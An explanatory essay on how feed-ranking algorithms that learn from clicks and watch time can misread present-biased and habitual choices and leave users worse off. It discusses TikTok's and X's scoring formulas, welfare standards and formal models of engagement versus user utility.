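# How algorithms that learn from people's choices can harm the people they serve: the role of cognitive biases

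## How algorithms learn from choices, and how biases enter the data

Recommendation systems are programs that select which posts, videos or products to show a person. Most learn from records of people's past behaviour, such as what they clicked, how long they watched and what they bought. Decision systems that imitate experts' judgements and chatbots that companies tune on users' ratings also learn from human choices. Psychologists and economists have documented many ways in which people's choices differ from what they want. A program that learns from those choices can pick up these mismatches and may then serve people badly, even when its maker means well.

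Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *The Inversion Problem* with a fictional "smart" pantry that records what its owner eats and orders more of it. The milk never runs out, and the pantry occasionally supplies a sample of an unfamiliar food that the owner turns out to like. But the owner has a weakness for crisps, and until now has managed it by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records that crisps disappear fast, so it orders large bags, then more of them, and the owner eats far more crisps than they want to. In the example, the manufacturer has no stake in selling crisps and aims only to make a pantry that people enjoy for long enough to buy another one or recommend it to friends.

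The argument behind the example has four premises:

1. The system infers what a person wants from what the person chooses.
2. People's choices depart from their wants systematically.
3. Optimisation acts on the departure: the system supplies more of whatever raises the measured behaviour.
4. The person ends up worse off by their own standard.

Because these errors are systematic, more data does not correct them. Random misclicks would mostly cancel over thousands of observations, and more data would bring the estimate closer to what people want. When the error is always toward the crisps, more data only measures it more precisely.

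Giving people more of what they consume does not always harm them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may have loved them and want more, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without worrying. The argument therefore predicts harm only where people's impulses differ from their considered preferences, and how much of a real feed fits that description is an empirical question. The argument also needs a standard for "worse off". Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan use the guest's long-run, thoughtful judgement, though philosophers and economists have defended other standards.

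### How a feed ranks its posts

The software behind a feed first gathers candidates, usually recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from strangers that resemble things the user has responded to. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely the user is to take actions such as liking, commenting on or sharing each post. The ranking code multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the products for each post, sorts the posts by their totals, and shows the user those at the top.

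The best-known example of such a sum comes from TikTok. In December 2021 the New York Times columnist Ben Smith reported on an internal document headed "TikTok Algo 101", which the company's engineers in Beijing had written for non-technical staff. A spokeswoman confirmed that it was authentic, according to the passage of the column quoted in Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times*. Gizmodo Australia reproduced the formula, which in slightly tidier notation runs:

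Score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times did not define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the natural interpretation: P is a predicted probability, E is an estimated watching time, and V is the value the company places on each behaviour. The document itself calls the equation "highly simplified", so the version in use surely has more terms.

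As an invented example of such a sum, suppose a like is worth 1, a comment 5, each second of playing time 0.05, and starting the video 0.1. For one user, a cooking lesson has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment, an expected 20 seconds of playing time and a 60% chance of being played at all. Its score is 0.10 + 0.05 + 1.00 + 0.06 = 1.21. A clip of two strangers quarrelling in a car park has a 4% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a comment, an expected 45 seconds of playing time and a 90% chance of being played, so its score is 0.04 + 0.15 + 2.25 + 0.09 = 2.53. The quarrel ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. Its score would be the same whether the user watched for those 45 seconds out of interest or because they couldn't look away. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) points out that the behaviours in TikTok's formula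 range from the nearly automatic (letting a video play) to the fairly deliberate (writing a comment), and that a simple weighted average does not specifically account for the difference.

X, formerly Twitter, has published more detail. It released the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), a Russian security-news report, says X added the working weights on 13 August. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, counts about sixty predictions for each post and describes a funnel from a few thousand candidates down to 35 posts. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and copying the link 20. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, and rare actions need large weights to affect the total, so these figures do not mean that X values one copied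 link as much as forty likes. The figures also date quickly. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of a later release, puts the like at 0.708.

X's sum also has negative terms. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* lists blocking, muting, reporting and tapping "Not interested" among the reactions that the model predicts, and Mick reports that the penalty for "Not interested" grew from 43.2 points in August to 55.72. These terms give users a way to object, but they capture only displeasure that people feel at the time and bother to express. If someone watches a video to the end and regrets it the next morning, watching it still counts as a positive signal.

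The weights come partly from experiments. In an A/B test, a company gives a random share of users a new version of the feed, perhaps with a larger weight on comments, and the rest keep the old one. After some days or weeks it compares the two groups and, if engagement is the goal, keeps the version that produced more. Because users are assigned at random, a clear difference between the groups is excellent evidence that the change altered behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that users welcomed the change, since the company judges the result by clicks and minutes, the same kind of data that trained the model. A trial of the smart pantry would find that households with large bags ate more crisps, so the large bags would be selected. Over many tests the small gains in engagement add up, and a feed can drift a long way toward whatever people find hard to resist without anyone at the company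 intending it.

### Why designers rely on choices

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. If a person who could have had either tea or coffee took tea, the economist records a preference for tea. Paul Samuelson gave an early statement of it in 1938. The approach is appealing because anyone can observe a choice, but nobody can check a person's report of an inner wish. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) traces economists' distrust of any measure other than behaviour to Vilfredo Pareto, around the start of the twentieth century.

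Engineers have a more practical reason for relying on engagement. Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), observes that a platform company may care about advertising revenue, satisfied users who return, and civic goals, but that none of these helps a program decide which post to show a user at a given moment. No one has a good way to trace so small a decision to its long-run effect, whereas engagement provides feedback on every post. The TikTok document fits this description well. Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind* reports that the document names four goals, including "long-term user value", but that the formula contains only predicted behaviours. The pantry's manufacturer would face the same difficulty. A repeat purchase would be some evidence of lasting satisfaction, but it might take ten years, while the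 eating data arrive every day.

Developers know that engagement is a proxy, and they change the measure when it fails visibly. According to Narayanan, YouTube ranked videos until 2012 by how often people clicked on them, and clickbait thumbnails spread across the site. YouTube then switched to expected watch time. This dealt with videos that people click on and immediately abandon, but it could worsen the problem of videos that people watch for longer than they would like.

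Morewedge and colleagues do not recommend replacing behavioural data with surveys, because decades of research show that people often cannot explain their own preferences. But they object to the assumption that behaviour reveals both what users rationally prefer and what will make them better off. They describe a reader who values news about the economy and the climate but feels able to handle only sport and entertainment after a day's work. Another reader might skip the economic news for lack of confidence in understanding it. Both would produce the same clicks as someone who simply prefers sport. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues use the term "inversion problem" for the task of working back from behaviour to the state of mind behind it. The gap between behaviour and preferences also shows up in current data: in a study of 715 X users, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm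 Disagrees With You* (2026), the feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them.

### Present bias, automaticity, habit and defaults

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards and costs, so that people reverse their own plans when the moment comes. Economists usually write it with two discount factors, in a form associated with David Laibson (1997) and with Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (1999). Let u₀ be the pleasure or pain a person gets today, u₁ tomorrow's, u₂ that of the day after, and so on. Seen from today, the whole stream is worth

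U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Delta (δ) stands for ordinary impatience, which shrinks a reward's value by the same proportion for each day of waiting. Beta (β), a number between 0 and 1, is a further discount on everything that does not happen right now. When β = 1, there is no present bias.

Suppose a person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 can watch a video that gives 4 units of pleasure now and 6 units of displeasure tomorrow, perhaps from tiredness. With the video in front of them, they value watching it at 4 − 0.5 × 6 = +1, so they watch. When planning a day ahead, they discount both the pleasure and the displeasure, value watching at 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1, and decide against it. Ordinary impatience, where β = 1 and only δ discounts the future, cannot produce this reversal, because considering the choice a day earlier would multiply the pleasure and the displeasure by the same factor without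 changing the sign.

The app records what the person watched but not what they had planned. Ten such videos on ten evenings are therefore counted as ten successes, and a ranking model will recommend more like them. Valued without discounting, as the person valued them when planning, each video left them 2 units worse off, or 20 in total. Morewedge and colleagues point out that algorithms observe people's preferences at the moment of decision and miss the ones they hold in foresight or hindsight. Sometimes, though, a plan does leave a record. They give the example of Netflix, whose users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow ones that the service recommends.

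Automaticity means acting quickly, with little effort, intention or awareness. It usually helps. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues note that automatic responses can beat deliberate ones where surroundings are predictable and people have had practice. But stereotypes and gut reactions also work fast, so quick choices tend to favour a person's own group more than slow ones do, even among people who would disown the bias on reflection. How much of this bias enters a dataset depends on which behaviours the company records. Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults about what they do on social media, streaming services and shopping sites. Respondents said they considered some actions far more carefully than others, often on the same platform.

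Habits are actions that people repeat because they have done them before in similar circumstances, and a habit can continue after the desire that started it is gone. Morewedge and colleagues note that most smokers want to quit, but their purchases would not show this.

Default effects arise because people tend to stay with whatever happens if they do nothing. Morewedge and colleagues illustrate them with retirement saving. Suppose that people save more when an employer automatically takes contributions out of future pay rises, and less when contributions reduce their current pay. An algorithm trained on data from the first scheme would infer that people prefer to save a lot, while one trained on the second would infer that they prefer to save little. Without a comparison group, neither dataset shows that the scheme affected how much people saved. Autoplay creates the same ambiguity in a video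 app, because playing time accumulates until the viewer stops the video.

### Unrepresentative data and the profit motive

Bias in people's choices is easy to confuse with a more familiar explanation for harmful algorithms, unrepresentative data. When a system works badly for some group, people usually suspect that the training sample contained too few of its members and that the remedy is to collect more data. Morewedge and colleagues accept that this happens, but observe that algorithms fail even when designers train them on the entire population. For example, a complete record of everyone's snacking still overstates how many crisps people want.

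The other explanation is that the firm understands the harm and accepts it for the money. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan distinguish between making users happier and extracting value from them, for instance by running more advertising than users would like. They assume there is no extraction and study a platform that aims only to improve its users' welfare. Such a platform can still fail to do so because it misinterprets their behaviour. Morewedge and colleagues add that algorithms built by non-profit organisations and governments, which have no shareholders, have also fallen short.

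A particular company may still be at fault. A firm may start out misreading its users, learn from its own research that it has done so, and leave the system as it is because engagement sells advertising. From then on it harms users knowingly, though the bias in the data has not changed. Misreading users and pursuing profit at their expense also call for different remedies. A well-meaning firm given better incentives would still not know which minutes of watching people regret, and knowing this would not by itself stop a firm that profits from those minutes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue that even someone who puts most of the blame on profit needs an account of how users behave, because regulators in other industries have needed one to decide which practices to restrict.

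## What it means for a user to be worse off

The owner of the smart pantry ends up worse off by their own standard, but most people have more than one standard. Mira, a hypothetical user, goes to bed at eleven and watches videos on her phone until one. She enjoys most of them, regrets the late night when her alarm goes off, and does the same the next evening. Whether the app has harmed her depends on which evidence counts: what she does, what she would choose on reflection, what she says she wants, how she judges the night afterwards, how happy she reports being, or what she would pay.

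### Six standards

If choice is the standard, people are better off with whatever they pick. Companies apply this standard when they judge a feed by engagement, and economists have long applied it to consumers. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, accept it for a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. They trust it less when people passively accept a default, face complex options, have little experience, respond to marketing, or choose something that brings enjoyment now and harm later. At four companies they discuss, 25% to 43% of new employees were in the retirement plan after six months if they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% if the company enrolled them unless they opted out.

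*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) defines a person's considered preference as the choice they would make after carefully processing all the information available at the time. In its notation, D is the actual decision, D* is the considered one, and ε = D − D* is the error. If Mira watches for 120 minutes and would choose 30 on reflection, her error is +90 minutes. Relying on revealed preference means assuming that ε is roughly zero. Using a nudge, a small change such as a new default that steers people without forbidding anything, means assuming that everyone errs in the same direction. A conventional recommendation system relies on the assumption that the errors average out to zero once the program accounts for the person and the situation. But nobody observes D*, and a researcher who has to infer it may substitute their own opinion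 of how people should spend their time.

Stated preferences are easier to collect because researchers only have to ask. Social media companies regularly survey their users' satisfaction, according to Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, and some experimental feeds rank posts by survey answers. But people may not do what they say they will. At one company that Beshears and colleagues describe, two thirds of survey respondents thought they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did.

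One way to judge whether people are worse off is to look at what they later regret. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan start by observing that many users seem to regret the time they spend on platforms, and in a survey that Ludwig and colleagues cite, more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more earlier in life. People who regret a choice have experienced its results, but their regret can also reflect facts they had no way of knowing when they chose. If Mira's manager moves a meeting forward to eight o'clock, she will regret the late night more, though staying up was no worse a decision when she made it. Ludwig and colleagues exclude such surprises from their standard. Regret may also have its own time bias, because by breakfast Mira is still tired but no longer enjoying herself.

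Other researchers ask people how happy or satisfied they are. Morewedge and colleagues, for example, cite users who felt better after four weeks away from Facebook. The economist Douglas Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly raises serious conceptual difficulties. It also raises practical difficulties. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that people who rate their lives as a whole give extra weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about. A questionnaire that opens with ten questions about phone use could therefore make phones look more important to happiness than they are.

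Willingness to pay measures gains and losses in money, which lets economists add them up across people. The amount depends heavily on how the researcher asks the question. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who chose between a coffee mug and cash valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who first received the mug and could then sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. Everyone went home with either a mug or money, so the only difference was whether they thought of the mug as already theirs. A study that pays users to give up an account puts them in the sellers' position, so its estimate will tend to be high.

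### Mira's two hours

With a few more invented details, the six standards give these results:

| Standard | Evidence about Mira | Verdict on the late night |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | She watches until one, night after night | Better off |
| Considered preference | With a clear head she would stop at half past eleven | Worse off |
| Stated preference | At six she says she wants an early night; at midnight she says she wants more of the same videos | Depends on the hour |
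| Hindsight | She is sorry at breakfast | Worse off |
| Reported well-being | Good mood for two hours, slightly low mood the next day | Depends on how long the low mood lasts |
| Willingness to pay | At eleven she would refuse $5 to put the phone away; at noon she would pay $3 for an app that locks it | Depends on the hour |

Whether the videos reduce her well-being depends on how their effects on her mood add up over time. If they lift her mood by 2 points for two hours, she gains 4 point-hours. If tiredness then lowers her mood by half a point for fourteen waking hours, she loses 7 and ends up 3 behind. If the tiredness lasts only five hours, she loses 2.5 and ends up 1.5 ahead. These totals count sleep as neutral, which is a guess because people can't report their mood while asleep.

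Mira's verdicts differ mainly by time of day, rather than between what she says and what she does. The regret she expresses at breakfast agrees with her decision to pay for a lock at noon, and her praise for the videos at midnight agrees with her scrolling.

Even after fifty nights, it is unclear whether the videos leave Mira worse off. An economist who trusts people's choices can argue that by then she knows exactly how the mornings feel and still thinks the videos are worth it. But bad luck or missing information is a much less plausible explanation for fifty mornings of regret than for one.

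### The case for the reflective self

Beshears and colleagues conclude that when present bias leads people to act against their earlier plans, economists cannot tell from revealed preference alone whether the plan or the behaviour should count, and need a further assumption to decide. Suppose someone plans at six in the evening to stop watching videos at eleven, then keeps watching. There is a good case for counting the plan, since the videos and the tiredness that follows are the same at eleven as they were at six, only closer.

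Beshears and colleagues propose six imperfect methods for estimating considered preferences and recommend using them together. The methods are to fit a model that includes people's mistakes, make people decide without a default, observe experienced people, average many people's choices, ask people what they prefer, and consult experts and people with training. Removing the default would be easy to try on a feed, for example by requiring a tap every half hour to continue. When one firm made new employees say yes or no to its savings plan, the enrolment rate was between the rates when employees were left out by default and when they were enrolled automatically, slightly closer to the rate under automatic enrolment.

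The method of observing experienced people is harder to reconcile with the reflective view. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, which suggests that many of the early fees were mistakes. Mira, however, still watches until one after hundreds of evenings to learn from. A defender of the plan can reply that experience reduces ignorance more than impatience. Beshears and colleagues also expect long-run choices to be better mainly in stable environments, and a feed that adapts to its user every night is hardly stable.

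Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, are more cautious. They define welfare by choice alone, but count x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, no matter when they decide or how the options are presented. Mira would choose half an hour of videos over two hours at six, but does the reverse at eleven, so neither option counts as better. If she never stays up until three when she could stop at one, then stopping at one is better than stopping at three. The compensation she would need for giving up the app also becomes a range. She would always keep the app if offered less than some sum and always take the money if offered more than some higher sum, and her answer varies in between.

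They also give a reason to trust each choice. Someone might trust the choice at six because choosing in advance protects against lapses of self-control, or the choice at eleven because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. Asking Mira which choice should count does not help, because she would have to answer before eleven, and her answer would be another choice made in advance.

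Bernheim and Rangel do allow an analyst to set some choices aside. Their clearest case is a choice made while misperceiving the options, as when an American visitor to Britain looks only to the left before stepping into the road. They treat an addict's choices in the presence of drug cues the same way, citing evidence from neuroscience that repeated use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward. To dismiss Mira's choice at eleven on this ground, an analyst would need comparable evidence about feeds. Alternatively, an analyst could keep only decisions that a person settles all at once, with a binding plan, because a decision made in stages mixes several points of view. In the standard model of present bias, the best plan is then the one the person would choose at the start. If the first period is short, that plan is nearly the one that someone without present bias would choose. This is a formal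 argument for favouring the reflective self, but it depends on excluding the evenings when Mira decides minute by minute, which are the ones in dispute.

### Whether a consistent self lies underneath

Infante and colleagues doubt that reflection would uncover anything so definite. They criticise "preference purification", in which an economist removes the errors from someone's choices and treats what remains as what the person really wants. They think this assumes that every human being has a perfectly rational agent inside, whose choices are distorted by faulty psychology.

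Their main argument concerns Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" who has Joe's feelings but no limits of attention, information, intelligence or self-control. He knows how much pleasure the cake will give and how much good the fruit will do. These facts need not give him a ranking of the two, because no known rule fixes how much health a given pleasure is worth. If they don't, he still feels Joe's pull toward whichever is at the front, and following it is not an error of reasoning. If rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to make up a ranking, which wouldn't show what Joe wants.

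They also argue that an economist cannot simply treat system 2, the deliberate kind of thinking, as the inner agent. Deliberate thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and seems largely to support it, so there is little reason to expect deliberate thinking by itself to produce complete and consistent preferences.

This objection works better for Joe, who has no complaint whichever dish he eats, than for Mira, who complains every morning. Infante and colleagues accept that a two-system model may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, and that people who pay more than they need to for identical energy have made a mistake. Their argument is strongest for the many small choices within a feed, where a user would be equally content with cookery or football and watches whichever comes first. In such cases, the user may have no considered preference for the algorithm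 to misread.

A later paper, *The econ within or the econ above*, defends a version of purification that does not assume an inner agent. It distinguishes how well a person reasons from how coherent their attitudes are, and bases purification on coherence. Infante and colleagues also leave room for a more modest practice they call regularisation, where an analyst tidies inconsistent choices into a form that a model can use, without claiming to have found the person's hidden preferences. The designers of a ranking program have to do something like this because the program needs a single score for every post.

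### Aspiration, approval and paternalism

In surveys, people may say what they would like to want, or what sounds respectable. Mira might tell a researcher that she would prefer documentaries and then skip every one. Beshears and colleagues agree that economists should not take such answers at face value, but reply that people also act for show, and that answers help to predict later behaviour. Answers can also reveal doubt. Investors who picked index funds with high fees were less confident in their choice than those who picked funds with low fees. A wish is harder to dismiss as talk when someone spends money on it, as Mira would if she bought the app that locks her phone to help her get an early night.

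The charge of paternalism is more serious. A designer who cuts Mira off after half an hour overrides her choice, and may be wrong about what is good for her. She may have a baby, and the two hours may be the only ones she has to herself. Ludwig and colleagues make this criticism of nudges toward retirement saving, since someone facing eviction may need to save less. They also note that less screen time is good on average, but not for someone who would use the screen time to claim benefits they are owed.

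Beshears and colleagues would choose consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation". They want governments to advise only when several measures of people's interests agree, and to withdraw when the measures conflict, as they do for Mira. The designer of a feed cannot withdraw, because posts have to appear in some order and autoplay has to be on or off. A designer who ranks by engagement puts what Mira wants at eleven ahead of what she wants at six, and one who imposes a time limit does the reverse.

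Letting the user set the limit herself answers much of the objection. Ludwig and colleagues' model for this is a savings programme called Save More Tomorrow, which offered 315 employees a conversation with an adviser; 286 wanted one. Those who met the adviser made different choices, whereas a single default would have treated them all alike. Among them, 28% raised their savings at once, 56% committed to start at their next pay rise, and 16% chose no increase.

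A research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute explains that Agan and colleagues use "preferences" as shorthand for more carefully considered decisions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure true preferences, but they argue that better estimates are still useful. They give the example of web search, where people tend to click on results near the top of the page even when a lower one would serve them better. Researchers measured this tendency by tracking people's eyes, and engineers improved the rankings by allowing for it, without a full account of what searchers were thinking.

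Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing whether people have reached their considered judgement by giving a small random sample of them extra information and suggestions, then seeing who changes their mind. People who have already reached it should change less. But suggestions can push people as well as inform them, so those who change their choice do not always choose better.

### Worse than intended and worse than nothing

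Researchers who argue that biased data leave users worse off than intended are comparing the system with what its designer or user meant it to do. This claim is weaker than saying users would be better off without the system. Suppose that, by whichever standard one prefers, an app that worked as intended would add 10 units a week to Mira's welfare. Her actual app adds 12 units through entertainment and news from friends but takes away 8 through lost sleep, for a net gain of 4. She is 6 units worse off than intended but still better off than with no app. If lost sleep took away 15 units, the net effect would be −3, and she would be better off without the app.

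The two claims need different evidence. Experiments that pay people to leave a platform compare it with whatever they do instead. Researchers have to compare one feed with another to find out whether a feed falls short of what it could do. Users may be better off with one of the two feeds even if they would be glad to have either.

It also matters whose intention sets the benchmark. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues note that if a company's real goal is engagement, an algorithm that predicts engagement has no inversion problem, because it does what its maker wants. Mira, who opened the app for twenty minutes of news from friends, can still end up worse off than she intended. When the maker means well, the benchmark is demanding, because most products fall short of their makers' hopes for ordinary reasons such as software faults or a small catalogue. A shortfall supports the argument about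 cognitive biases only if the system caused it by misreading people's choices.

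## Mathematical models of users with self-control problems

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg and colleagues, presents a mathematical model of a well-meaning platform that misreads its users. The platform's owners can see how long people stay but not what they get out of it, so they treat longer sessions as a sign of happier users. The model gives the exact conditions under which that inference is correct. The paper has no estimates for any real feed, so it does not establish how often those conditions hold, and the numbers below are illustrations.

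### A session in two parts

A user opens an app and sees items one at a time, such as posts or short videos. System 1, the user's impulsive side, reacts only to the item just seen. System 2, the deliberate side, looks ahead. Four quantities describe the session:

- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", as with crisps.
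- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to system 2 for as long as it wants more.
- W is what the user would have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.

At first the user wants to be there, and each item gives them v but makes them forgo W. After each item, there is a probability of 1 − q that all further items will be worth nothing to system 2. Even then, the user can leave only when an item fails to hook system 1. A session therefore has a part the user wants, followed by an overrun.

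The wanted part contains one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. Its expected length is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q), and each item yields v − W on average. The overrun has a first item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) items, each costing W. Putting the two parts together:

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

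Expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The overrun lowers utility and raises length, and the platform sees only length.

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. Accounting for the risk of getting stuck, it does so only if (v − W)/(1 − q) is at least pW/(1 − p). Otherwise, utility and session length are both zero. A user who still wants more has no reason to leave early, because the rest of the session looks the same as it did at the start.

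Suppose W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, and the platform makes its content more moreish without changing anything else:

| p | Wanted items | Overrun | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any fixed v, q and W with v greater than W, the session is longest when the user's utility is zero. As long as the user still opens the app, a higher p lengthens the session, because p/(1 − p) has the slope 1/(1 − p)², which is positive. Utility changes smoothly with p, so if it is above zero, p can rise slightly and the user will still open the app and stay longer. The maximum therefore lies where utility reaches zero, at p = 1 − W/[(v − W)/(1 − q) + W], which is 5/6 here.

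An engineer who tuned this feed would see engagement double and then collapse when the user went "cold turkey". In a real population the collapse would be spread out, because some people have better alternatives to the app than others. A user with W = 0.5, for example, would keep opening the app until p reached 15/16. The people with the best alternatives would leave first, and those who remained would have longer and longer sessions. A firm that tracked only the average session length of its active users would therefore see steady improvement.

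### When longer sessions are better sessions

Suppose instead that p stays at zero and the platform finds better material, which raises q from 0.8 to 0.9 and v from 2 to 2.1. The session again grows from 5 items to 10, but the user's utility rises from 5 to 11. The platform observes a 10-item session in both cases, so it cannot tell from session length whether the user gained 11 units of utility or none.

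Most changes to a feed probably affect several quantities at once. A gripping programme can also be a good one, so let moreishness and value rise together, with p = z and v = 2 + z. Utility is then 5(1 + z) − z/(1 − z). Its slope, 5 − 1/(1 − z)², is zero at z = 1 − 1/√5, or about 0.55, where the session lasts 6.2 items and utility is 6.5. Up to that point, engagement and utility rise together, and the user is better off than with content that never hooks anyone. Beyond it, the overrun grows faster than the value, so utility falls while sessions keep getting longer. Session length peaks at about z = 0.905, with 14.5 items and a utility of zero. A platform that started at z = 0 and checked its early changes against a user survey would find engagement an excellent guide to utility, and could then keep relying on it well past the point where more engagement makes users worse off.

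Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "content manifold" for the set of combinations of p, q and v that a platform can reach by changing what it shows. The platform controls visible features, such as a video's topic or length. Each choice puts it at some point on the manifold, but the platform doesn't know which point. Kleinberg and colleagues compare manifolds to food: the most engaging items on a "salad" manifold are also good for people, while those on a "junk food" manifold are not. If a platform draws each item at random from several sources, the feed's p, q and v are the weighted averages of the sources' values, so a platform with a few genres can reach any mix of them.

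They prove that the point with the longest sessions can differ from the point with the highest utility only by having a higher p, or a higher q together with a lower v. The second case has nothing to do with self-control. Take two sets of cookery lessons with p = 0, so that nobody acts on impulse. Clear lessons with v = 3 and q = 0.5 hold the learner for 2 videos and give a utility of 4. Padded lessons with v = 1.3 and q = 0.9 hold the learner for 10 videos and give a utility of 3. Optimising for engagement therefore favours the padded lessons. Evidence that a feed's engagement and its users' welfare diverge is thus not enough to show that cognitive biases are responsible.

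The paper also shows that maximising engagement is nearly harmless when none of the content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Suppose no item hooks system 1 more than 5% of the time, every v lies within 0.05 of 2, and the best possible session averages 5 items. By the paper's formula, the user then loses at most 0.61 units of utility, out of about 5.

### Autoplay, breaks and the number of options

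Autoplay raises p without changing the videos, because it gives system 2 fewer chances to interrupt viewing. The effect is larger when p is already high. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.14 items to the overrun, whereas raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 1.67. Autoplay could therefore have a trivial effect in an app for science lessons but harm users of a celebrity gossip app, where p is likely to be higher.

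Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder to take a break as an item with low moreishness and low value that does nothing to satisfy the user's appetite for content. Suppose that one item in ten becomes a break with p = 0, v = 0 and q = 1, and that it takes as long as a video. In the feed above with p = 0.8, averaging gives p = 0.72, q = 0.82 and v = 1.8. The session shortens from 9 items to 8.1, and utility rises from 1 to 1.9. In the feed with p = 0, the same breaks lower utility from 5 to 4.4, because they interrupt someone who was going to leave on time. So breaks help only where content is moreish, but a company that tested them on engagement alone would drop them there because they shorten sessions.

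Some apps let the user pick the next video from a page of previews. Having to choose interrupts system 1, but each preview is another chance to tempt it. If each has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% with five previews and 65% with ten. More previews also give system 2 something better to choose. In most of the cases that Kleinberg and colleagues computed, the number of previews that maximised engagement was higher than the number that was best for the user.

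They also found an exception. One example is a user who wants exactly one video. Half of all videos are worth 1.05 and half 1.011, W is 1, and each preview has a 1% chance of hooking system 1. With one option, the user watches whatever appears. With two, the risk of getting stuck is greater, so the user leaves if both are worth only 1.011. Expected viewing falls from 1.01 videos to 0.77, while utility rises slightly, from 0.020 to 0.022. A platform that maximised engagement would therefore offer this user too few options.

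### Users who steer the feed

Users in this model either come or stay away. Real users often suspect that the feed is learning from them, and may skip a video they would enjoy to see fewer like it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much users lose by doing this. In Shirali's model, system 2 decides whether to start an item and system 1 decides how long to stay with it. The algorithm maximizes engagement. It keeps an estimate of the user's type and updates it each time the user accepts or refuses an item.

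In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs absorb and distract her. Suppose she listens for 20 minutes when she accepts the singer and for 5 when she accepts calm music. If she always accepts both, the algorithm gets more listening time by recommending the singer. For calm music to bring it more, she has to accept the singer less than a quarter of the time (5/20), and each time she refuses, she misses a song she would have somewhat enjoyed.

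If enough other users want calm music too, the algorithm will offer it from the start and she need not give up anything. If most of them prefer the singer, she has to refuse the singer to show that she is different. Suppose the singer is worth a to her in each round and calm music is worth b, with b larger, and she discounts each later round by a factor γ. Accepting the singer forever is worth a/(1 − γ). Refusing once, with nothing in that round and calm music in every later one, is worth γb/(1 − γ). Refusing is therefore better only if γ is greater than a/b. Shirali restates this as a condition on her planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must be longer than b/(b − a) rounds.

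With b = 10, she needs to look 2 rounds ahead if the singer is worth 5, 10 rounds if the singer is worth 9, and 20 if the singer is worth 9.5. Steering is hardest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one. She then loses little each time she gives in, but she gives in every round and the losses add up. A user whose horizon is too short serves the algorithm's objective, even though users in this model commit to a strategy first and the algorithm responds to it.

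Users need a shorter horizon if they can press a button that signals disinterest and takes a small effort to use. Someone who presses it no longer has to prove her type by refusing the singer outright, so she can enjoy the singer some of the time. With b = 10, a = 9 and an effort of 0.25, the required horizon falls from 10 rounds to 8. The reduction is larger when the two items hold her attention for similar lengths of time. If calm music holds it for 16 minutes and the singer for 20, the horizon falls to 3.05. The button therefore helps least when the tempting item is much more engaging than the better one, which is also when an engagement-driven feed gains most from showing it.

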